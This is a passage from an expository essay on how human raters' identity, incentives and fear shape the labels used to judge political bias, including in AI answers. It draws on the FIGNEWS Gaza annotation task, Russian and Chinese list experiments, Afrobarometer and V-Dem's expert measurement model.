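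The students' frequent use of "unbiased" also helps explain their low kappa with other teams. They chose the same label as other teams 38.7% of the time, close to the average of 39.0%. But their heavy use of one popular label raised the agreement expected by chance, which lowers kappa. Sina therefore looks much more isolated when measured by kappa than by raw agreement.

### Explanations other than identity

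The ten-to-one ratio fits the suspicion that Palestinian raters overlook hostility to Israel. It fits several other explanations as well, beginning with the guidelines.

Duaibes and colleagues took their definition of bias from United Nations and European bodies that deal with racism and discrimination. Their guidelines define bias as an unfair prejudice against a person or group, typically on grounds such as race, religion or nationality. A rater who applies this definition strictly might not label a post biased if it calls an air strike a massacre, because it condemns what an army did, but might do so if it calls all Gazans complicit, because it condemns people for who they are. If the posts condemned Israel mostly for its conduct and Palestinians mostly as a people, an even-handed rater would label more posts biased against Palestinians than against Israel.

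The students also followed a rule that a post which only quotes a biased statement counts as unbiased. In the paper's example, a post quotes an Israeli army statement that Hamas and Islamic Jihad exploit religious institutions "for terrorist purposes". The students were to label the post unbiased because it adds no comment. The rule applies equally to quotations from Hamas spokesmen. Many news posts are little more than a quotation, so the rule probably accounts for some of the students' many "unbiased" labels.

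Discussion also shaped the labels. An expert reviewed all the students' labels for the first two batches, which the organisers used to compare teams, and gave feedback. After the labelling, students who had worked on the same posts met to discuss their disagreements and changed a label when they could agree on a new one. If the team submitted the revised labels, as seems likely, 61.4 partly measures how well the students resolved their disagreements in those meetings. The expert's feedback may also account for some of the difference between Sina and the others.

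These data don't show whether Sina's labels reflect its raters' Palestinian nationality or their legal training. Sina had ten law students, and only ten of the 85 raters gave social science or law as their field, so these may be the same ten people. Sina also labelled twelve batches, while most teams stopped after two. Three teams, including Sina, supplied 56% of the labels behind the figures for "all sixteen teams".

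Other teams' results also count against explaining the labels by identity alone. In *GroningenAnnotatesGaza at the FIGNEWS 2024 Shared Task*, Khatib, Gemelli and colleagues (2024), who worked at Dutch and Italian universities, labelled 42% of their posts biased against Palestine, a much larger share than Sina did. SQUad agreed least with the other teams, with a kappa of −0.2. Its method may explain the gap, because Al-Mamari, Al-Farsi and Zidjaly (2024), in *SQUad at FIGNEWS 2024 Shared Task*, defined their own categories of bias and combined manual labels with a language model. Pareti, Heierli and colleagues (2024), a team with members in Switzerland and Italy, had the third-lowest kappa, 14.4, even though they had stressed in *Bias Bluff Busters at FIGNEWS 2024 Shared Task* that raters should be aware of their own biases.

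Finally, the posts themselves may have leaned one way. The organisers took equal numbers of posts from each language and selected them for popularity, but didn't balance them by side. Some of the non-Hebrew posts are evidently written from an Israeli point of view, such as the French one about "our war". An accurate rater might have found several times more bias against Palestine than against Israel, and FIGNEWS has no independent standard for the correct ratio.

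A better experiment would separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of nationality. Researchers would recruit Palestinian and Israeli law students and give them all the same posts. Half of each group would use Sina's guidelines, and the other half would use guidelines written by Israelis. If the labels depended on the guidelines and not on nationality, the guidelines would explain most of Sina's ratio. If they depended on nationality instead, the ratio would look more like a partisan reading.

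### Did the Hebrew prime the raters?

The lean was strongest in Hebrew, where the teams together labelled 52% of posts biased against Palestine and 2.5% biased against Israel. In the other four languages, the averages were 23% and 13%. Without the Hebrew posts, the overall ratio of anti-Palestine to anti-Israel labels would fall from 2.7:1 to 1.8:1.

Zaghouani and colleagues consider this consistent with the media of a country at war, but they also worry that seeing the source language primed the raters. The spreadsheet listed it beside every post, and a rater who sees "Hebrew" may expect hostility to Palestinians and read an ambiguous sentence that way. Since no rater was known to be a native speaker, most probably judged these posts from a machine translation, which can lose irony or tone that might have changed their minds.

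The organisers suggest that a future edition could hide the source language and show only translations. Budak and colleagues used a similar control when they hid outlets' names from some of their raters. It would work less well here because raters could often infer a post's origin from its text. One Hebrew post ends, in translation, "Fight until the Hamas Nazis are destroyed. Israel Lives!" Hiding the language would matter more for dull posts, where raters have little else on which to base their labels.

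Sina labelled either 28% or 37% of Hebrew posts as biased against Palestine, a lower share than for the teams overall. Two tables in its paper conflict, apparently because the Hebrew and French columns were swapped in one of them. If seeing Hebrew primed raters, it doesn't seem to have affected the Palestinian team more than the others.

### Prizes for agreement

FIGNEWS was also a competition. One prize went to the team whose members agreed most with each other, and another to the team whose labels came closest to the other teams' labels. A third was for quantity, and a fourth was for guidelines, which the organisers scored half on an eight-point checklist and half on the team's kappa. None of these prizes depended on whether labels were correct, because there were no correct labels to compare them with.

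| Team | Kappa within team | Kappa with other teams | Guidelines checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPColab | 78.8 | 27.7 | 7 |
| JusticeLeague | 64.4 | 19.9 | 4 |
| Sina | 61.4 | 11.8 | 3 |
| Groningen Annotates Gaza | 43.5 | 25.3 | 3 |
| The Lexicon Ladies | 37.2 | 29.1 | 7 |
| SQUad | 23.4 | −0.2 | 8 |
| Average of all sixteen | 44.5 | 21.9 | 6.1 |

A team can raise its internal agreement by training its members thoroughly, but also by recruiting people who already think alike, discussing disagreements until someone gives way, or adopting a crude rule. For example, a guideline that labelled every post mentioning Hamas "biased against Palestine" would produce very high agreement.

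A prize for closeness to other teams discourages labelling by a private rule, because the labels won't match anybody else's, but it also rewards the typical view among the teams that entered. If a seventeenth team, from Tel Aviv, had labelled the French post about Hamas and hundreds like it "unbiased", it would have finished near the bottom whether or not its labels were better than the others'. If sixteen Israeli teams had entered alongside one from Birzeit, the Birzeit team would have been an even bigger outlier.

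The scores that Zaghouani and colleagues report give limited support to their conclusion that clear guidelines are crucial. The five teams with full checklist scores averaged a kappa of 35 among their members, while the five with the lowest checklist scores averaged 51. A checklist can show whether guidelines contain examples and a procedure for hard cases, but not whether the procedure works.

### How three researchers became "human judgment"

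*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a study from BRAC University in Bangladesh, later used the posts to test language models. Three researchers relabelled a subset of the posts with the same seven labels. Their kappas were between 0.65 and 0.68. They settled the remaining disagreements in weekly meetings and used the resulting labels, rather than the sixteen teams', as the "human benchmark" for several models.

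Without guidelines, GPT-5 chose the benchmark label for 55% of 2,961 posts, with a kappa of 0.34. Banik and colleagues conclude that models "fail to detect genuine political bias" and react to charged words where people weigh context. But the FIGNEWS teams averaged a kappa of only 0.22 with one another. Although the comparison is rough because the posts and procedures differed, GPT-5 agreed with the three researchers behind the benchmark better than one team usually agreed with another. Its kappa of 0.34 is therefore weak evidence that a model reads bias differently from humans in general.

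The study's guidelines explain some of the gap. Banik and colleagues criticise a model for treating "terrorist" and "occupation" as signs of bias, yet their guidelines list calling Palestinians terrorists as a sign of bias against Palestine and the word "occupation" as a sign of bias against Israel. They also criticise the model for confusing a quoted speaker's view with the author's, but their guidelines list a headline in which Iran's president "accuses US of genocide in Gaza" as an example of bias against others. Under their own rule about quotations, the Birzeit students would probably have called that headline unbiased.

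The guidelines can also count leaving out one side's reasons as bias, which has a strange effect on short news. They label a headline about Joe Biden responding to a "Hamas Terrorist Attack on Israel" as biased against Palestine, partly because it leaves out Palestinian grievances. They label a report that Israeli gunboats broke the truce and bombed Khan Yunis as biased against Israel because it leaves out possible security concerns. This treats the two sides alike, but it makes almost any one-line report of an attack biased against the attacker. A model trained on such labels would learn to include the attacker's reasons whenever it describes an attack. In the invented hospital case, it would give half of its answer to the position of A's government.

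Banik and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are a consensus and not an absolute truth. That caveat is easy to overlook when the labels become training data. They trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on the labels, and it reached 77% accuracy. That figure measures how well the model predicted what these three people would decide.

Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) relied on even fewer people in *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram*. They had 736 messages labelled by hand as pro-Israel, pro-Palestine or neutral, without a second annotator, so no kappa can be calculated. They used these labels as ground truth and trained a model that then labelled 87,617 messages. They also tried scoring messages by keywords, counting "ceasefire" and "refugee camp" as weak signs of a pro-Palestinian stance and "two-state solution" as a weak sign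 of a pro-Israeli one. A message supporting both a ceasefire and a two-state solution could therefore be scored as neutral.

### Two Kenyans change the labels

The raters in all these projects had to use the labels they were given, but an earlier project let its raters change them. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) collected 20,297 hostile social media passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. They wanted affected communities, rather than companies or governments, to define what was harmful. Independent local fact-checkers found the passages, labelled how extreme they were, and recorded which group each one targeted.

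Kenya had two raters, both men. When they checked each other's work, their kappa on the target group was 0.50, the lowest of the four countries. The researchers asked them about the passages on which they differed and found that they disagreed about how to label the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, who make up about 17% and 13% of Kenya's population and were then in power. One rater had labelled them ethnic minorities because the rest of the country lines up against them in many political disputes. The other had labelled them indigenous groups because he thought they were too large and too well represented in government to be minorities.

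After several discussions, the raters and researchers agreed on a new label, "large ethnic groups", instead of having an adjudicator pick one answer, which could have raised the kappa. The raters then reviewed every passage labeled "ethnic minorities" or "indigenous groups", including those on which they had agreed. The new label became the most common target in the Kenyan data, with 2,273 passages, leaving only 77 under "ethnic minorities" and 195 under "indigenous groups". No passage from the other three countries received the new label.

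The choice mattered because the target affects what a platform should remove. The project defines "exclusionary" speech, which usually calls for removal, as speech that concerns the exclusion of vulnerable groups. "Dangerous" speech also calls for removal, and it must target people who are historically disadvantaged and vulnerable to harm. Speech that is only "derogatory" generally stays online. A rater who considers the Kikuyu a powerful majority could leave up a threat that a rater who considers them a vulnerable minority would take down, so the raters also had to reconsider how extreme the affected passages were.

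The new label describes a group's size, but the rules on removal depend on how vulnerable the group is. A Kikuyu family can belong to Kenya's largest ethnic group and still be the only Kikuyu family on its street. The two raters agreed on a name for the Kikuyu, but that doesn't settle whether a threat against that family is dangerous speech, and they agreed little on how extreme the passages were (kappa 0.13).

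## Emigrants, residents and respondents who are afraid to answer

The law students at Birzeit and the two Kenyan raters lived in the places the posts were about. During a war, a developer often can't recruit residents safely, so it recruits emigrants, who speak the language, know the place names and don't have to pass through checkpoints. In the invented hospital case, the developer would hire the cousin instead of the resident.

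*Are Migrants More Extreme Than Locals After War* (Hall, 2016) compares migrants in Sweden with locals in Bosnia, surveyed at the same time in 2010, and finds that on the whole the migrants held less conflict-prone attitudes. This goes against the common suspicion that emigrants hold harder views than the people who stayed, because they don't have to live with the consequences. Hall calls this a key assumption of the research on migrants and conflict, and one that nobody had previously had the data to test directly. A large survey of former Yugoslavs in Sweden suggests why the migrants were less extreme. Those who had found a place in Swedish society gave less support to the ideology of the conflict, apparently because they were more secure economically and identified with more than one group.

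The migrants in Sweden may still be poor substitutes for Bosnians in Bosnia. If life in a new country softens people's views, a panel of emigrants will hold milder views than the people it stands in for, and it may approve answers that those people would find insulting. Hall also asked these questions almost fifteen years after the Bosnian war ended, so the findings may not apply to emigrants from an ongoing war.

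### Who leaves, and who volunteers

Emigrants from the same country can lean in opposite directions depending on where they went. In Turkey's presidential runoff in May 2023, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won about 52% of the vote in Turkey, according to official results. He won about 67% among Turkish citizens who voted in Germany, but less than 20% among those who voted in the United States. A developer that recruited raters from among these voters would get about two Erdoğan supporters for every opponent in Cologne, but more than four opponents for every supporter in New York.

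This could happen even if living in Germany changed nobody's politics. Many Turks in Germany descend from workers whom West Germany recruited between 1961 and 1973, often from conservative provincial towns, while Turks who move to the United States are more often students and professionals. It also matters when people left. A war may drive out one side's supporters in its first year and the other side's when the front moves. Somebody who left ten years ago may never have seen the checkpoint.

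Volunteering then selects people a second time. Only about half of the eligible voters in Germany took part in the runoff. Most people of Turkish origin who had become German citizens couldn't vote, because German law then usually required them to give up their Turkish citizenship. Rating takes more time than voting, so volunteers may be even less typical. If an emigrant community is evenly split between two camps, but 1% of one and 3% of the other answer an advertisement for raters, three quarters of the applicants will come from the second camp.

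A designer can partly correct a panel's lean by weighting its raters. To match the vote in Turkey, each Erdoğan voter on the German panel would count as 0.78 of a rater (52/67) and each opponent as 1.45 (48/33). These weights correct the panel's split between supporters and opponents, but an Erdoğan voter in Cologne may still read an answer differently from one in Konya. Weighting also requires a trustworthy figure for opinion in the home country. Turkey's election provided one, but in a country that jails people for opposing a war, the figure has to come from surveys, and the respondents may be hiding their views.

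### How a list experiment works

After the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian state threatened opponents of the war with enormous fines and up to 15 years in prison, as Chapkovski and Zakharov (2022) note in *Do Russians want to punish fellow citizens who oppose the war*. An opponent who tells a pollster "I support it" is falsifying a preference, which means publicly stating a view they don't privately hold.

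A list experiment lets people tell the truth without revealing it. The researcher divides respondents at random into two groups. The control group reads J items that are safe to discuss and reports how many it agrees with, without saying which. The treatment group does the same with a list that also contains the sensitive item. The difference between the average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive item:

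estimated share = average count with J + 1 items − average count with J items

In the border town, the safe items might be four statements about bread prices, football, schools and the weather, and the sensitive one might be "A's army shelled the hospital". If the control group averages 2.10 and the treatment group 2.63, the difference of 0.53 means that about 53% of the town blames A's army. If a resident answers "three", the interviewer can't tell whether she blames A's army.

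The estimate is right only if people count honestly and the extra item doesn't change how they count the others. Honesty is hardest for people at the ends of the scale, because their totals reveal their answer to every item. A resident who agrees with all five statements would reveal that she agrees with the sensitive one by answering "five". Where it is dangerous not to support a leader, answering "none" would reveal that she doesn't support him.

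The method also needs many respondents, because opinions about bread and football add noise to the result. When 1,600 people answer a direct question and about half say yes, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. If the same people are split into two groups of 800 for a list experiment, and their counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin is about 10 points. Matching the direct question's margin would take 16 times as many respondents, or 25,600.

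### Russian support for the war

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, ran a list experiment on 4 April 2022, less than six weeks after the invasion. The safe items were monthly payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion. The sensitive item was "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". When asked directly, 68% of the control group said they supported those actions, but the list experiment estimated support at 53%. *Solid support or secret dissent* (2022), which used a different online sample of 3,000 Russians, reported figures of 71% and 61%.

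The respondents to the April survey are especially relevant here because they were paid workers on Toloka, a Russian platform where people also label data for AI. They were younger, more urban and better educated than Russians overall. Weighting by gender, age and education narrowed the gap from 15 points to 10, but Chapkovski and Schaub didn't rely on the weighted figures because online workers may differ from other people in ways that weights don't capture.

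Fear may not be the only reason for the gap. In a later experiment, 87% of the people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly. In the list experiment, their support was similar to that of people who relied less on television. Chapkovski and Schaub take this as a sign that some respondents say what they think is socially appropriate. Raters may do the same even when they face no threat.

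### Were Russians afraid to talk about Fidel Castro?

Work on Vladimir Putin's popularity gives strong grounds for caution about treating a gap between a direct question and a list experiment as a measurement of lying. *Is Putin's popularity real* (2017), by Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, added list experiments to two national surveys by the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, in early 2015. In January, the control group supported an average of 1.11 of three other politicians, and the treatment group, whose list also included Putin, supported 1.92 of four. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin (95% confidence interval 70% to 91%), while 86% said they did when asked directly (85% to 88%). Three further experiments that winter gave 79% or 80%. The researchers concluded that most of his support was real.

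They considered errors in both directions. *Is Putin's Popularity Real* (2015), their memo on the same data, notes that 33% to 37% of the January treatment groups claimed to support exactly one politician. Some of these people may have supported nobody and been afraid to answer "none". If all of them had done this, Putin's support would have been only 44% to 47%, but nobody in the treatment groups would have supported only Putin.

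The opposite error is artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount items as a list gets longer. It makes the sensitive item look less popular than it is, so respondents who answered the direct question honestly appear to have lied. To check for it, Frye and colleagues ran a placebo experiment in which the added name was Fidel Castro's. Russians had little reason to lie about Castro, yet support for him was 51% in the list experiment and 60% in response to the direct question. A placebo about age showed no deflation, since both methods found that about 28% of respondents were over 55.

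*Is Putin's popularity (still) real* (2023), a follow-up by the same team, made the method look worse. The gap for Putin in 2020 and 2021 ranged from 9 to 23 points, but the gaps for the placebo names had grown too, so the result was weaker evidence than it would normally be that many more Russians had started lying.

| Person and date | Direct question | List experiment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
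| Fidel Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% (25–44%) |
| Leonid Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% (30–47%) |
| Pavel Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% (10–26%) |
| Alexei Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% (15–30%) |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% (54–72%) |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% (32–49%) |

Brezhnev led the Soviet Union until 1982, and Grudinin is a businessman who ran for president for the Communist Party. The two methods' results agree only on support for Navalny, the opposition leader. This was the most dangerous opinion in the table, because he had recently survived a poisoning and gone to jail.

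Anyone who attributes the Putin gap to fear therefore has to explain why Russians would hide their views of Castro and Brezhnev but not of Navalny. Frye and colleagues think it more plausible that the lists understated support for everyone, and that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested. Oddly, if the lists understated Navalny's support too, it was considerably higher than the 22% who said they supported him. The researchers also allow that the error may differ between politicians, in which case these lists can't establish how popular anyone was.

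A rough correction is to subtract Castro's gap from Putin's. For June 2022 this leaves 7 points, with a 95% interval of about −5 to 19 if the two estimates are independent. When the team replaced the other politicians on the lists with statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level", the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so the same subtraction leaves no positive gap to attribute to fear.

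The 15-point gap in support for the war is about as large as the gap for Castro in June 2022. Simply subtracting one from the other would be wrong, because Levada's interviewers met people face to face and the Toloka workers answered online. Frye and colleagues mention a similar online experiment on Putin in which the error was in the opposite direction and made him look more popular than he was.

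Comparing cautious people with bold ones gives better evidence that some of the Toloka workers were afraid. Chapkovski and Schaub split the sample by willingness to take risks. In the more cautious half, support for the war was 66% in the direct question and 46% in the list experiment. In the other half, the method made little difference. If miscounting caused the gap, it should appear in both halves, unless cautious people are also worse at counting.

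### Larger gaps in China

List experiments in China have produced even larger gaps. Researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and again in November, with quotas for age, gender, income and province. When asked directly, about 94% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping. In the list experiments, the figure was 65% to 70%. Between 85% and 89% agreed when asked directly that China's system of government is best, compared with just over 50% in the list experiments. For comparison, a meta-analysis of 21 studies found that people in authoritarian states overstate their support for the regime by 14 points on average.

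The Chinese results may have the same problem as the Castro result. In Russia, lists of statements understated Castro's popularity by 31 points, and the Chinese lists also consisted of statements, such as "I love being close to nature". The researchers ran several checks, but none used a placebo like Castro. About half of the respondents also gave inconsistent answers about harmless subjects such as hiking when asked first directly and later in a list. Excluding these respondents made little difference to the main results.

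Among people who said directly that they wouldn't protest against the government, only 8% gave fear as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that they wouldn't protest because they were afraid. Deflation would have lowered that estimate, so it's unlikely to explain the difference. Careless answering could have raised the estimate, because random counts tend to pull it towards 50%, but a difference this large suggests that at least some of the fear was real.

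The results for ethnic minorities show how this could mislead a developer. In the June survey, minority respondents were about 5 points more likely than Han Chinese to say directly that they supported Xi. In the list experiments, they were about 20 points less likely to support him. If both figures are right, direct questions made the group with more reason to fear the state look more supportive of Xi when it was actually less supportive. In November, however, minority respondents were slightly less likely than Han Chinese to express support directly, so the list result is more dependable than the direct one.

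People may not feel safe even when answering through a list. Interviewers in China have reported that some people count the items on their fingers, revealing which ones they choose. People who answer online may worry about surveillance instead. The researchers therefore treat their estimates of support as upper limits, though true support would be higher if the estimates were deflated.

### Who people think is asking

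Fear also depends on where respondents think their answers will go. Afrobarometer, which surveys public opinion across Africa, asks people who they think sent the interviewer, and some of them name the government. *The autocratic trust bias* (Tannenberg, 2017) uses this question to compare more than 140,000 respondents in 36 countries. People who believed the government had commissioned the survey gave significantly different answers to questions about their relationship with the state in the more autocratic countries, but not in the more democratic ones. On one question, their answers differed from those of other respondents by 25% in Guinea and 4% in Ghana. The published version, *The autocratic bias* (2022), extends the analysis to more than 228,000 respondents in 37 countries.

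Nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so people who suspected the government was behind the survey may have differed from the others to begin with. Perhaps loyal citizens find it natural for their government to ask their opinion. Tannenberg found no difference between the groups on innocuous, apolitical questions. That rules out a general habit of agreeing with the interviewer, but not a difference in loyalty.

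*Sensitivity bias reported trust in political parties* (2021) found that people who thought the government sponsored the survey reported different levels of trust in both ruling and opposition parties than people who named Afrobarometer as the sponsor. The paper's explanation is that respondents who expect the sponsor to see their answers adjust them to what they think the sponsor wants. A rater who believes a ministry will see their ratings has the same incentive.

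People also respond to what they think their neighbours will tolerate. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* tested how video clips affected people's willingness to give feedback on a law. Before watching, participants rated themselves as more tolerant of opposition to the law than other people. The clips seem to have worked largely by changing what viewers believed others thought of the law and of those who spoke against it. In four Russian surveys, information about Putin's popularity changed people's support for him, and list experiments suggested that the change was sincere. A project that shows raters the majority's mark, or rewards them for matching it, as FIGNEWS did, may therefore change their actual opinions as well as what they are willing to write.

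### What carries over to rating AI answers

An indirect question can work for AI answers if the developer only needs to know how a group sees them. One group of residents could read three chatbot answers on safe subjects and report how many they find biased. Another group could do the same with those three answers and the one about the hospital. The difference between the groups' average counts would estimate the share of residents who find the hospital answer biased. The developer should also run a placebo test, replacing the hospital answer with a harmless one and checking that the list gives the same result as a direct question.

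List experiments would be impractical for training a model because they never record the choices that a reward model learns from. They would also be an expensive way to grade one answer, since each needs hundreds of people to produce one percentage with a wide margin of error. They are more realistic as an audit, where the developer collects ordinary marks on everything, then runs list experiments on a few contested answers to see whether residents can speak freely.

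Repetition also weakens the protection. Most survey respondents answer a few lists and leave, but a rater may work for months. Suppose two raters each complete 100 lists that contain a contested answer. They judge the safe answers alike, and their counts have a standard deviation of 1. If one rater always finds the contested answer biased and the other never does, their average counts will differ by one point, while each average has a margin of error of only 0.2. Anyone with access to the records could tell them apart. Raters in an audit should therefore see only a few lists each.

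An endorsement experiment is another way to measure the same opinions. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers ask respondents about a policy but tell only some of them that a particular political figure supports it. The difference in approval between the two groups measures how people feel about that figure without asking them. Researchers have used the method to study support for militant groups. In the hospital case, a developer could show all raters the same paragraph about rebuilding the town and tell half of them that A's government wrote it. If the residents who are told this give lower ratings than those who aren't, residents probably trust that government less than their direct answers suggest. A rater who is frightened enough may still give the government's paragraph a high mark, so the method measures only the resentment that people are willing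 to reveal indirectly.

Anonymity is harder to transfer to a rating platform. The Chinese surveys collected no names or email addresses and used IP addresses only to identify each respondent's county. A platform has to know more about its workers because it must pay them, stop them from opening several accounts and remove those who click at random, and it does all of this by account. It can withhold names from the developer, but a court or a security service can still demand the records.

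Cutting the link between marks and accounts would protect raters better, but the developer could no longer check anyone's work. The developer could pay a flat fee for each batch and delete the link as soon as the batch passes a test on neutral subjects. Raters would have to trust that the developer had deleted it. This seems worth doing for residents of a war zone, even if it lets some careless work through.

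Platforms often advertise tasks without naming the client, which leaves raters to guess who it is, and those who are already afraid may guess the worst. The African surveys suggest that some people suspect the government even when an independent organisation is asking. A believable statement of who is paying, who will see the marks and where the company stores them would probably reassure raters more than hiding the client. It offers little comfort when the client is a government, a case that a later section covers. Academics who grade their own governments have a related problem, because a country may have so few specialists that an anonymous one is easy to identify.

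Researchers can also try to identify answers influenced by fear after collecting them. *Measuring the impact of self-censorship on political party support in Afrobarometer data* looked for signs of self-censorship in interviews, used them to separate "clean" answers from suspect ones, and re-estimated party support in 34 African countries. With thousands of interviews, this can show how sensitive a result is to fear. On a panel of ten residents, removing the suspect raters could leave only those who were already comfortable with the authorities.

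Emigrants are still useful because they can often say things that residents can't, though those with relatives at home may be careful too. A developer should recruit emigrants in more than one country, record where each one lives and when they left, and report emigrants' marks separately from residents'. If the cousin in one country and the emigrants in another both call the hospital answer biased towards A, while nearly everyone in the town calls it balanced, the developer can't tell from the marks alone whether the residents disagree or are afraid. An audit with lists could help show which explanation is right for the town as a whole, but it wouldn't identify which residents had marked the answer honestly.

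## Country experts who grade their own governments

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, relies on experts who grade the government they live or grew up under. Each year it updates scores for 182 countries on questions such as whether courts are independent, whether officials harass journalists and whether the state kills its opponents. International bodies use the scores in ways that can affect a country's standing. Like the resident of the border town, many of the experts therefore have a stake in what they rate.

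### Five experts for each question

V-Dem aims for at least five experts to answer each question about a country. *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.1 for each country and topic. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, and about two thirds of all experts are, according to V-Dem's *Organization Management v16*. V-Dem relaxes this rule for a few countries where taking part could endanger residents, or where it can't find qualified residents who are independent of the regime. Most experts are academics, and three quarters have a doctorate.

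V-Dem disqualifies candidates with close ties to a political party or to senior officials, past or present. Where impartial people are hard to find, it tries to recruit experts with differing political views. This fallback is closer to what a designer would need in a war, when few well-informed people are impartial.

V-Dem neither confirms nor denies that a particular person took part, because disclosure would endanger some experts or their relatives, and nobody can predict which countries will become repressive later. Secrecy also makes it harder for a government to pressure the people who grade it, though experts may still adjust their scores out of fear.

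Experts rate their confidence in each score from 1 to 100. In a questionnaire at the end, V-Dem asks about their age, sex, education, job and country of origin, and about what they think democracy means. It also asks them to rate democracy in their own country and in several well-known others from 0 to 100. V-Dem publishes every expert's scores without names.

The experts work alone, unlike the Birzeit students, who met to settle their differences. V-Dem uses disagreement among the experts to estimate how uncertain a score is, and it would lose that information if they conferred.

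### From five scores to one estimate

In one question, experts rate how free a country is from political killings, from 0 (killings are systematic) through 2 (occasional) and 3 (a few isolated cases) to 4 (none). Two experts who know of the same three deaths might choose 2 and 3, because one considers them "occasional" and the other "isolated". An average of their scores would reflect both what happened in the country and how each expert reads the words.

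Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, separate the two with a latent-variable model, a statistical model of something that nobody can observe directly. It assumes that each country has a true level of freedom from political killings in each period, somewhere on a continuous scale. Each expert perceives that level with some error:

perceived level = true level + error

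Experts differ in the typical size of their errors, σ, and an expert with a small σ is more reliable. Each expert also has personal thresholds, the points on the scale where one answer gives way to the next. An expert gives a 3 when the perceived level falls between that expert's threshold for a 3 and threshold for a 4. If F is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

probability of a 3 = F((threshold for a 4 − true level) / σ) − F((threshold for a 3 − true level) / σ)

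Suppose a country's true level is 0.6, and an expert with a σ of 0.5 has thresholds of −0.5 for a 2, 0.5 for a 3 and 1.5 for a 4. This expert has a 54% chance of giving the country a 3 and a 41% chance of giving it a 2. A stricter but equally reliable colleague, whose thresholds are half a point higher, has a 21% chance of giving the same country a 3 and a 67% chance of giving it a 2.

V-Dem has only the experts' scores, so its software searches for the combinations of true levels, thresholds and error sizes that would make those scores likely. This produces a range of plausible levels for each country and period. V-Dem publishes the middle of the range and an interval that has a 68% chance of containing the true level, if the model's assumptions hold. The interval is wider when few experts answered or when they disagreed. More reliable experts have more influence on the estimate.

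An expert's reliability is estimated from how well their scores fit with everyone else's, so an expert who alone noticed something true would look unreliable.

Counting the same agreement many times would also make experts look better than they are. In several northern European countries, every expert gives the top score for every year since the Second World War. Pemstein and colleagues treat such a run of identical scores as one observation, since the experts probably made one judgment and applied it to the whole period. A project that rates AI answers has the same problem if it counts agreement on fifty nearly identical answers as fifty separate successes.

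### Why a 2 and a 3 may mean the same thing

The model can compare experts on the same panel because they score the same country over the same years, often more than a century of them. Comparing countries is harder. Suppose all five of country A's experts give it a 2 and all five of country B's experts give it a 3. B may have fewer political killings, or the two countries may be equally violent, with a strict panel in A and a lenient one in B. Both explanations fit the scores, and adding another hundred experts who each scored only their own country would not show which is right.

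V-Dem compares the two panels through experts it calls bridge coders, who score a second country over a long period. If one of A's experts also scores B and gives it a 3, the gap is probably real, but if that expert gives B a 2, A's panel is probably strict. Coppedge and colleagues count about 600 bridge coders, who score 2.5 countries each on average. Another 350 experts scored several countries for a single date, usually in 2012. The model assumes that experts on the same country have similar thresholds, so the scores of someone who rates two countries also provide information about colleagues who rate only one.

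Even so, few experts know a second country well enough to score it, and Coppedge and colleagues say that bridge coding doesn't fully solve the problem. V-Dem therefore added anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented countries, without names or dates, that experts everywhere can score. A vignette for the question on killings might describe a country where police murder two or three opposition organisers a year and the leaders neither order nor approve of the murders. If A's experts give the invented country a 2 and B's give it a 3, A's panel is stricter, because both panels had the same facts.

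In 2015–16, V-Dem showed its first 116 vignettes, covering 31 questions, to 599 experts from 94 countries. It writes each vignette to fall near the border between two answers, where strict and lenient experts are most likely to differ. It replaces vignettes that experts rank inconsistently, and in 2018 it replaced about a fifth of those that performed worst. Experts may skip the vignettes, but often nearly 80% of those returning for a new round have answered them.

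Where there are few links between panels, the model relies on the assumption that all panels are equally strict. It starts from each country's ordinary average score and moves away from it only as far as the data require. Pemstein and colleagues chose this starting point after a more neutral one pulled poorly linked countries towards the middle of the scale. Under that earlier version, the Netherlands' estimate fell in 2013–14, even though this was the only period in which all its experts agreed that it had no political killings.

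### Loyalty looks like a real gap

Vignettes show how strict experts are in general, but not whether they favor or dislike a particular real government, because an expert who rates the president at home leniently has no reason to do the same for an invented one. The table adds this kind of bias to the example of A and B and leaves out random error. The invented country has a true level of 0.6.

| | Real gap | Strict and lenient panels | Loyal panel in B |
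|---|---|---|---|
| True level of A | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| True level of B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Threshold for a 3 among A's experts | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Threshold for a 3 among B's experts | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| How much B's experts overrate B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Score for A from its own experts** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score for B from its own experts** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Score for the invented country from A's experts** | 3 | 2 | 3 |
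| **Score for the invented country from B's experts** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

V-Dem has only the data in the last four rows. It can use the vignette to distinguish strict and lenient panels from a real gap, but a loyal panel produces exactly the same scores as a real gap.

Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in thresholds, and they are still looking for a way to handle experts who apply different thresholds to different countries. A bridge coder from A might notice that B's experts overrate B, but the model would have only that coder's rating against five that agree. If A and B were at war, the coder's lower rating might also reflect hostility toward B.

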